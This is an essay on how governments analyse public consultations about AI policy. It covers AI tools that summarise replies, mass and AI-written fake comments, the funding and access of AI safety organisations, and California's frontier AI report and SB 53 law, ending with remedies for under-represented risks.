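A tool with 76% precision and 76% recall has a combined score of 0.76, and so does one with 90% precision and 66% recall. The second tool is usually right about the themes it assigns but misses about a third of those it should find. Anyone worried about lost opinions would want to know the recall, but the page gives only the combined score.

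The incubator considers the errors acceptable because they had a "negligible impact" on the ranking of themes. This is a sensible test if officials only want to know the most common concerns. It is much less reassuring about rare concerns, which rank at the bottom whether or not the tool finds them.

Departments can pay up to £100,000 to have one consultation analysed, and early tests suggested that Consult would do the work for a four-hundredth of the usual cost. AI also saves time. British officials read the 11,520 replies on copyright without it, and the government published its first results almost ten months after the consultation closed. With AI, ISED took about three months for a similar number of respondents.

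Australia used AI more cautiously in its 2024 consultation on the guardrails it later dropped. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) says that officials removed personal details, let respondents opt out, and still read every submission. They also compared the AI's results with an analysis done without it. They had trouble predicting costs and extracting the results, and some summaries were inaccurate or too general. The OECD's account gives no accuracy figure. Australia received only about 300 submissions, so reading them all was easy, and it is unclear how much work the AI saved.

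### How a summary loses a warning

Suppose 60 of Canada's 64,600 answers had described the same dangerous fault in hospital software. The pipeline built its themes from common answers, so it has a theme for AI in health care but none for this fault. It would file all 60 under health care, along with thousands of hopeful remarks about shorter waiting times.

ISED's checks could easily have missed this. A success rate of 90% allows about 6,460 errors, and getting all 60 answers wrong would lower the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Staff reading a random sample of 500 answers would have a 63% chance of seeing none of the 60. Even if they saw one, they might not have thought a single complaint worth mentioning in a national summary.

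A minority opinion can also disappear when the software sorts it correctly. If 900 people want stricter regulation and 100 want less, the software may file all 1,000 under "regulation", and a summary saying respondents want "clear and balanced rules" will misrepresent nearly everyone. Counting responses for and against would prevent this, but it would not help with the hospital software, where what the 60 people know matters more than their number.

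External researchers advised ISED to use the task force's reports when looking for "meaningful minority opinions" in the responses, though ISED does not say what it found. The reports could work well for subjects the experts had thought about. They would be less likely to help identify concerns that nobody on the task force shared, and the groups that boycotted the consultation had complained about such gaps in the task force's membership.

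The simplest safeguard is for people to read every response, which may be practical. Reviewers of the Scottish responses took a median of 23 seconds to check each one. At that speed, ten people could check all 64,600 Canadian answers in just over a week. Careful reading would take longer, but the software could show reviewers unusual answers first instead of leaving them out. It could also attach an exact quotation to every label, as Bertaglia and colleagues required in their study of EU replies, so that readers could trace claims in the summary to the people who made them.

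US agencies would have a legal reason to take such precautions when they write binding rules. An agency that relied on a list of the most common themes could overlook a rare but significant objection, like the one in *Ohio v. EPA*, and lose in court.

### Comments written by AI

Governments also receive comments that no person wrote, and did so before today's language models existed. In 2021 the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 US proposal about internet regulation were fake. One college student sent more than seven million of them under invented names.

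Language models make fake comments harder to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through the government's website. They made up over half of the 1,810 comments received. People he asked to tell them apart from genuine comments did no better than chance. He then told the agency what he had done and asked it to disregard the fake comments.

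Officials have usually dealt with mass campaigns by looking for identical or nearly identical letters. A language model can word each letter differently at almost no cost, so this check can miss a campaign. The number of separate letters is then an even poorer measure of how many people care.

But many people who use AI to write a comment will have a genuine opinion. A tool that cuts the work from two hours to ten minutes removes much of the effort that, in Olson's theory, keeps individuals silent, and it may be most helpful to people who find official language difficult. Their comments could include less personal experience, though, since models asked to imitate public comments in the *DOCKET* study used far fewer arguments from personal experience than real commenters did.

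Rejecting every AI-written comment would therefore exclude some of the people who are hardest to reach. Officials could instead check that a real person submitted each reply and judge the argument on its merits. ISED's summary of the 2025 replies mentions no check for AI-written text or invented respondents. ISED's 2026 survey on transparency, which asked how to detect AI-generated content, was anonymous.

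## Safety organisations and risks spread over everyone

Consultations miss the views of people who never reply, even if officials check that a real person sent each reply. Nearly everyone has an interest in avoiding an AI catastrophe, such as a pandemic started with a model's help or a system that its developer can no longer control. But hardly anyone has enough at stake personally to write to a ministry about it. A few dozen non-profits and research bodies, usually called safety organisations, focus mainly on severe harm from advanced AI. They are rare among respondents to most consultations, but two AI safety campaign groups were among the three sponsors of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models.

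### Counting safety organisations

Most published counts have no category for safety organisations. Aaronson and Moreno, for example, counted Australia's non-profits together, so a group worried about engineered pandemics is counted with one worried about consumer credit. The alternative is to pick out the safety organisations from published lists of names. Careful readers could disagree about a few of them, and the lists leave out anyone whose name the government withheld.

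| List | Names | Safety organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Online replies to the UK white paper, 2023 | 207 | None that clearly qualifies |
| Registered supporters of SB 53, 2025 | 56 | 13 |
| Civil society reviewers of an international report on AI safety, 2026 | 30 | About six |

Only the first of these lists comes from a consultation. The entries on it that come closest to safety organisations are Labour for the Long Term, a political group, and a Cambridge research centre that studies AI much more broadly. The same list includes at least 20 organisations of artists, publishers and other rights holders, although the white paper was not mainly about copyright. Another 150 replies came by email, and the UK government did not name who sent them, so some may have come from safety organisations. The government reported that "a few" respondents raised existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's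 survival, and that a few suggested moratoriums or compulsory kill switches.

Nobody has published a full count for the US AI Action Plan. Carvão and colleagues describe safety advocates as a small, close-knit camp, but the two members they discuss, Anthropic and Intel, are companies. Only one of the 45 submissions they read closely came from a safety organisation, the Center for AI Policy. In its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), the center first agreed with the White House that good policies could secure American leadership, then warned that current AI was insecure and unreliable. Government Technology reported that the center asked for outside auditors to check advanced models for national security risks.

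*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the bill's supporters. The 13 safety organisations are the AI Futures Project, AI Lab Watch, ALTER, Apart Research, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Center for AI Policy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Existential Risk Observatory, the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, Nonlinear, Redwood Research and the Secure AI Project. Encode, which campaigns on several kinds of AI harm, appears three times under slightly different names. Counting it once, as a safety organisation, would change the safety organisations' share from 13 of 56 to 14 of 54, or about a quarter.

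Registering support for a bill takes much less work than answering 33 questions about a white paper. The bill was also about these groups' own subject, whereas the white paper covered AI in every industry. Both differences probably help explain why so many more of these groups took part in California.

### Who pays for them

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, lists four sources of grants: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Most of SFF's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life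 Institute cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars.

These donors are patrons who sustain a cause that its beneficiaries will not pay for. The arrangement is fragile, because much of the field could fall silent if two or three households stopped giving. It also gives those households a large say in which dangers governments hear about.

### California's report on frontier AI

In September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training the largest models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group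 on the subject.

The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 18 March 2025, with an online feedback form, and the final version on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) report receiving over 60 replies. These were split unusually evenly, as academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter and so none of the three sent more than half.

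The form was aimed at experts, which probably kept the total small. Another 24 named reviewers had seen the draft before it went online. Most were academics, and one worked at a safety organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The final version has a chapter on what commenters said and what the authors changed. Three changes correspond closely to the comments.

| Subject | Comments on the draft | Change in the final version |
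|---|---|---|
| Using training compute to decide which models a law covers | Some called it useful and necessary, others wanted the authors to reject it more firmly | Stronger criticism of relying on compute alone |
| Whistleblowers | Asked for a fuller discussion of their protection | Added protection for people who are not employees |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Questioned the lack of precise definitions | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition |

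Bommasani and colleagues also added new evidence on the risks of frontier models and a discussion of constitutional challenges to compulsory disclosure. Some commenters had objected to comparisons with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues responded at least partly by writing more about positive incentives for companies.

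This is better documentation than most governments provide, but it has two gaps. The authors did not attribute comments to individuals or organisations, in line with the privacy terms on the form, so nobody outside the group can tell whether safety organisations or companies asked for a particular change. They also say the revisions reflected their own further review and the rapid pace of AI development as well as the feedback. The three changes in the table are therefore evidence of uptake, and probably of influence in some cases, but outsiders cannot identify which respondents had that influence.

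### From the report to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 ten weeks before the draft report came out. At that point, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) only stated an intent to create safeguards that might include the working group's findings. Wiener later filled in the details, and in the findings of the finished law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature credits the group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". The group's three leaders praised the law in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

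The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks, and can fine the large ones for breaking their own plans, but it does not set a standard of safety.

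The legislature weakened the bill considerably in its last weeks.

| Subject | Working group's report | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Favoured independent evaluation | Independent audits from 2030 | No compulsory audits |
| Whistleblowers | Suggested looking beyond employees | Included contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | Advised against general measures of company size | $100 million | $500 million |
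| Risks from models used inside the company | Said policy should take account of them | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum fine | No figure | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The nine organisations registered as opposed to the bill, or opposed unless it was amended, all represent business. Consultation records rarely contain such direct evidence of influence. Business still failed to stop the law, even though companies had spent millions on a last attempt, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

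Both sides used the working group's report to support their arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted its warning that small companies can also build dangerous models, and argued that the revenue threshold ignored this. They also quoted a passage about disclosing security weaknesses carefully. Supporters could point to the report's emphasis on independent evaluation, but the audits were dropped anyway.

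One comment can be traced most of the way into policy. People who used the feedback form asked for more on whistleblowers, and protection for non-employees was added, but the legislature then removed contractors from the bill. Outside testers, who might be the first to notice a dangerous model, therefore lost the protection they would have had under the earlier version. The narrow definition of reportable incidents survived, but businesses had wanted that too.

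The report's effect on the law is easy to exaggerate. Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill had already included audits and a public computing cluster, and the cluster survives in SB 53. SB 53 differs mainly in that it relies on disclosure and is much lighter. The working group's findings gave Wiener a reason to make that change, but so did the veto, since Newsom would have to sign the new bill too.

SB 53 disappointed some supporters of stricter rules. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans, and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Independent audits would have partly solved this.

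### Why catastrophic risk may lack defenders

The argument that consultations under-represent catastrophic risk is an extreme case of Olson's theory. Suppose a testing rule would reduce by one in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that kills 80 million people, about 1% of humanity. On average the rule would prevent 8,000 deaths. For any one person it removes a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which US regulators would value at a little over $10. If writing a comment takes $50 worth of time, that is more than the person's own gain in safety is worth, even if the comment were certain to get the rule adopted. A company that expects the rule to cost it $20 million has a strong financial reason to comment.

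Most of the people at risk also live outside the country holding the consultation. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so if the deaths were spread evenly, a US agency that considered only Americans would count about 340 of the 8,000. People in Kenya or Bangladesh could reply to a US request for information, but the agency has little reason to give their interests equal weight. If a disaster could end human civilisation, most of the people it would harm have not been born yet.

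Uncertainty makes the case for the rule even harder to make. At $10 million per life, preventing the 340 American deaths is worth $3.4 billion, many times the company's costs. But the company can document its costs with invoices, while the rule's supporters have to defend a guess, because nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 change in the chance of something that has never happened. If the true change is one in ten million, the benefit to the whole country falls to $3.4 million, which is less than the rule costs that one company.

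People harmed by AI can often organise afterwards, as artists did over copyright. The victims of a catastrophe cannot do so if it kills them, and organising comes too late if the damage cannot be undone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an international group of experts on the resulting "evidence dilemma". Rules adopted early may turn out to be useless, but if policymakers wait for proof, it may be too late to act.

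Opinion polls partly support the claim that consultations miss a widespread concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most individuals who replied to the AI Action Plan consultation wrote about copyright instead. However, agreeing with a poll statement takes little effort and does not mean that a person would put extinction ahead of jobs or rent. The poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, also campaigns on AI risk. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

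### Donors, developers and access

The first objection is that safety organisations already make up for the public's silence. A donor who cares about all 8,000 deaths will pay for a submission that none of the potential victims would write, and a good submission needs only one author. SB 53 shows what such groups can do. Its three sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Unions, parents' groups and privacy campaigners also supported them. Research on lobbying in Brussels and Washington suggests that broad coalitions are more effective than lone organisations.

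I would be wrong to conclude from one success that the donors have solved the problem.

 The coalition got a law, but donors could not stop the legislature from removing its audits when business objected.

AI companies sometimes press for safety rules, although Olson's theory would not predict this of firms that have to pay for them. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in 2023 OpenAI suggested to the Australian government that future models be licensed. Part of Anthropic's reasoning, in its letter to the California legislature, was that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law, companies might cut back their safety work to compete. A developer that already pays for testing also benefits if its rivals have to pay for it.

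This makes companies useful allies on some rules but unreliable on others. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, and its letter, as the committee printed it, contains no request to restore the audits. Safety organisations are more likely to ask for practices that no developer has adopted yet. Their independence is also open to question because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic.

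Critics also say that safety organisations have better access to officials than their numbers justify. In October 2023 Politico reported that a group funded by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of a network of fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In Britain, a minister told Parliament in February 2024 that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI supported the government's approach (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Neither organisation is among the 207 named respondents to the white paper, though either may have replied by email.

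Safety organisations can also contribute through expert reviews. They made up about six of the 30 civil society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarises the scientific evidence for governments. The civil society list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, so trade associations are hard to classify here as well as in consultations. Industry reviewers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

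A count of consultation replies understates safety organisations' opportunities to influence policy, as the critics say, but their access has not reliably produced results. The British government that cited their support never introduced the binding requirements it had argued for, and its successor had not done so by September 2026. Companies also have fellows, advisers and meetings, and they have far more money for lobbying.

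### Discrimination and loss of privacy

AI already causes harms that are spread over many people, such as biased hiring and the misuse of personal data. These harms differ from catastrophic risk in ways that matter for consultation. Victims of discrimination are alive, can describe what happened and can sometimes sue. Carvão and colleagues report that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights listed wrongful arrests, refused loans and lost jobs in its reply on the AI Action Plan. Safety organisations cannot produce an equivalent list for a catastrophe.

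Many people harmed by AI don't know that it was involved. Respondents to the UK white paper said that people cannot challenge a decision if nobody tells them how it was made, and that suing on their own is expensive. Participants in the UK government's meetings with civil society strongly supported an ombudsman who could handle complaints about AI. An ombudsman would help someone refused a loan by a faulty system, but would be no use after a catastrophe.

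Rules written for one kind of harm may not cover another. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That definition would not cover a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants.

In several recent disputes, catastrophic risk has done better than risks such as discrimination. The EU's code of practice kept loss of control on the list of risks that developers must always assess, but moved discrimination to a list with weaker requirements. Australia dropped its planned duties for high-risk uses of AI and later announced duties for frontier developers. These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that governments neglect catastrophic risk because nobody speaks for it.

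One plausible explanation is that rules for frontier models impose costs on only a handful of developers, some of whom accept the rules, while rules against biased decisions impose costs on every bank, insurer and large employer that uses AI. Another is that governments see cyberattacks and biological weapons as matters of national security. Neither explanation means that the rules are strict enough. But respondents who warn about present harms have some reason to fear that a focus on extreme risks draws attention away from those harms, as Connected by Data argued in 2023.

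### Decisions without a consultation

The public had no chance to comment on some of the most important decisions about advanced models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the government's other actions that summer amounted to licensing in practice. The administration finalised the framework in August without an open consultation. In early November 2026 officials were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

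Safety organisations had asked for testing before release, so the framework may match one of their main requests. Without seeing the framework's text, they cannot tell whether officials test for the dangers they had in mind or what happens if a model fails. Companies that take part presumably know more. Officials have good reasons to keep some details of security tests secret, but those reasons don't apply to basic rules, such as which models the framework covers.

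Even in an open process, late changes can leave organisations little time to respond. California's legislature published its final changes to SB 53, which removed the bill's audit provisions, on 5 September 2025. Anyone who had supported the bill because of the audits had six days to notice before the committee's hearing. The committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions.

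### Remedies and their record

Representative surveys are the cheapest way to hear from people who don't respond to consultations. The UK government acknowledged that written responses may not represent public opinion, and it runs a regular survey of attitudes to data and AI. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Officials can learn from such figures that a concern is common, but seldom what to do about it.

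Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, tried to get more detailed advice from ordinary people. Participants read short stories about harms AI might cause in the news media, then suggested who should act and how. The researchers reduced the suggestions to 228, asked a second group to rate them, and used a language model to turn the most popular ones into one-page summaries for policymakers.

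People who had never thought about AI policy could evidently produce usable ideas, but the organisers had a lot of control over the subject. A language model wrote the stories, and one of the researchers replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms with others that seemed easier for policy to address. Barnett and colleagues tested whether the method could inform policy, but did not test whether any government would follow the advice.

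Citizens' assemblies give randomly chosen people time to hear experts and debate a question. Their record depends heavily on what politicians have promised to do with the results. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. France's climate convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals, and President Macron promised to pass on nearly all of them unchanged. The government then weakened many of them, and in 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly could consider catastrophic risk without people having to organise first, but it would still leave out people in other countries and future generations.

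A more direct way to deal with the cost of replying is to pay public-interest groups to take part. California has done this since the 1980s in proceedings on electricity, gas and telephone services. A group that makes a "substantial contribution" to a decision can recover its costs from the utilities, which pass them on to their customers. The scheme has sustained expert consumer groups for decades. But groups are paid only afterwards, so they need money to begin with. Officials also have to record whose arguments they used, a condition most AI consultations would not meet. For safety organisations, public money would also reduce their dependence on a few donors, though it would give governments some power over their critics.

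Several countries have appointed an advocate for future people. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse five years later, after members complained about its interference. Hungary created an ombudsman in 2008 and made the post subordinate to another official in 2012. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot block anything. The commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. Ministers cited the cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much the commissioner influenced the decision. Giving such advocates real power would make them harder to ignore, but it also seems likely to create opponents.

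A duty to give reasons for rejecting comments is best suited to warnings that few people raise, because it applies regardless of how many people send them. US agencies already have this duty when they write binding rules. However, it gives well-funded respondents a reason to overwhelm agencies with material, and agencies often answer a comment without changing the rule.

A lighter version could work for white papers and requests for information. Officials would publish a list of the distinct arguments they received, answer each one once and say what kind of organisation had made it. Bommasani and colleagues came close to this with a small team and over 60 replies. They published the main criticisms and their own changes, but did not explain each rejection, saying only that they held "different views" on many of the criticisms.
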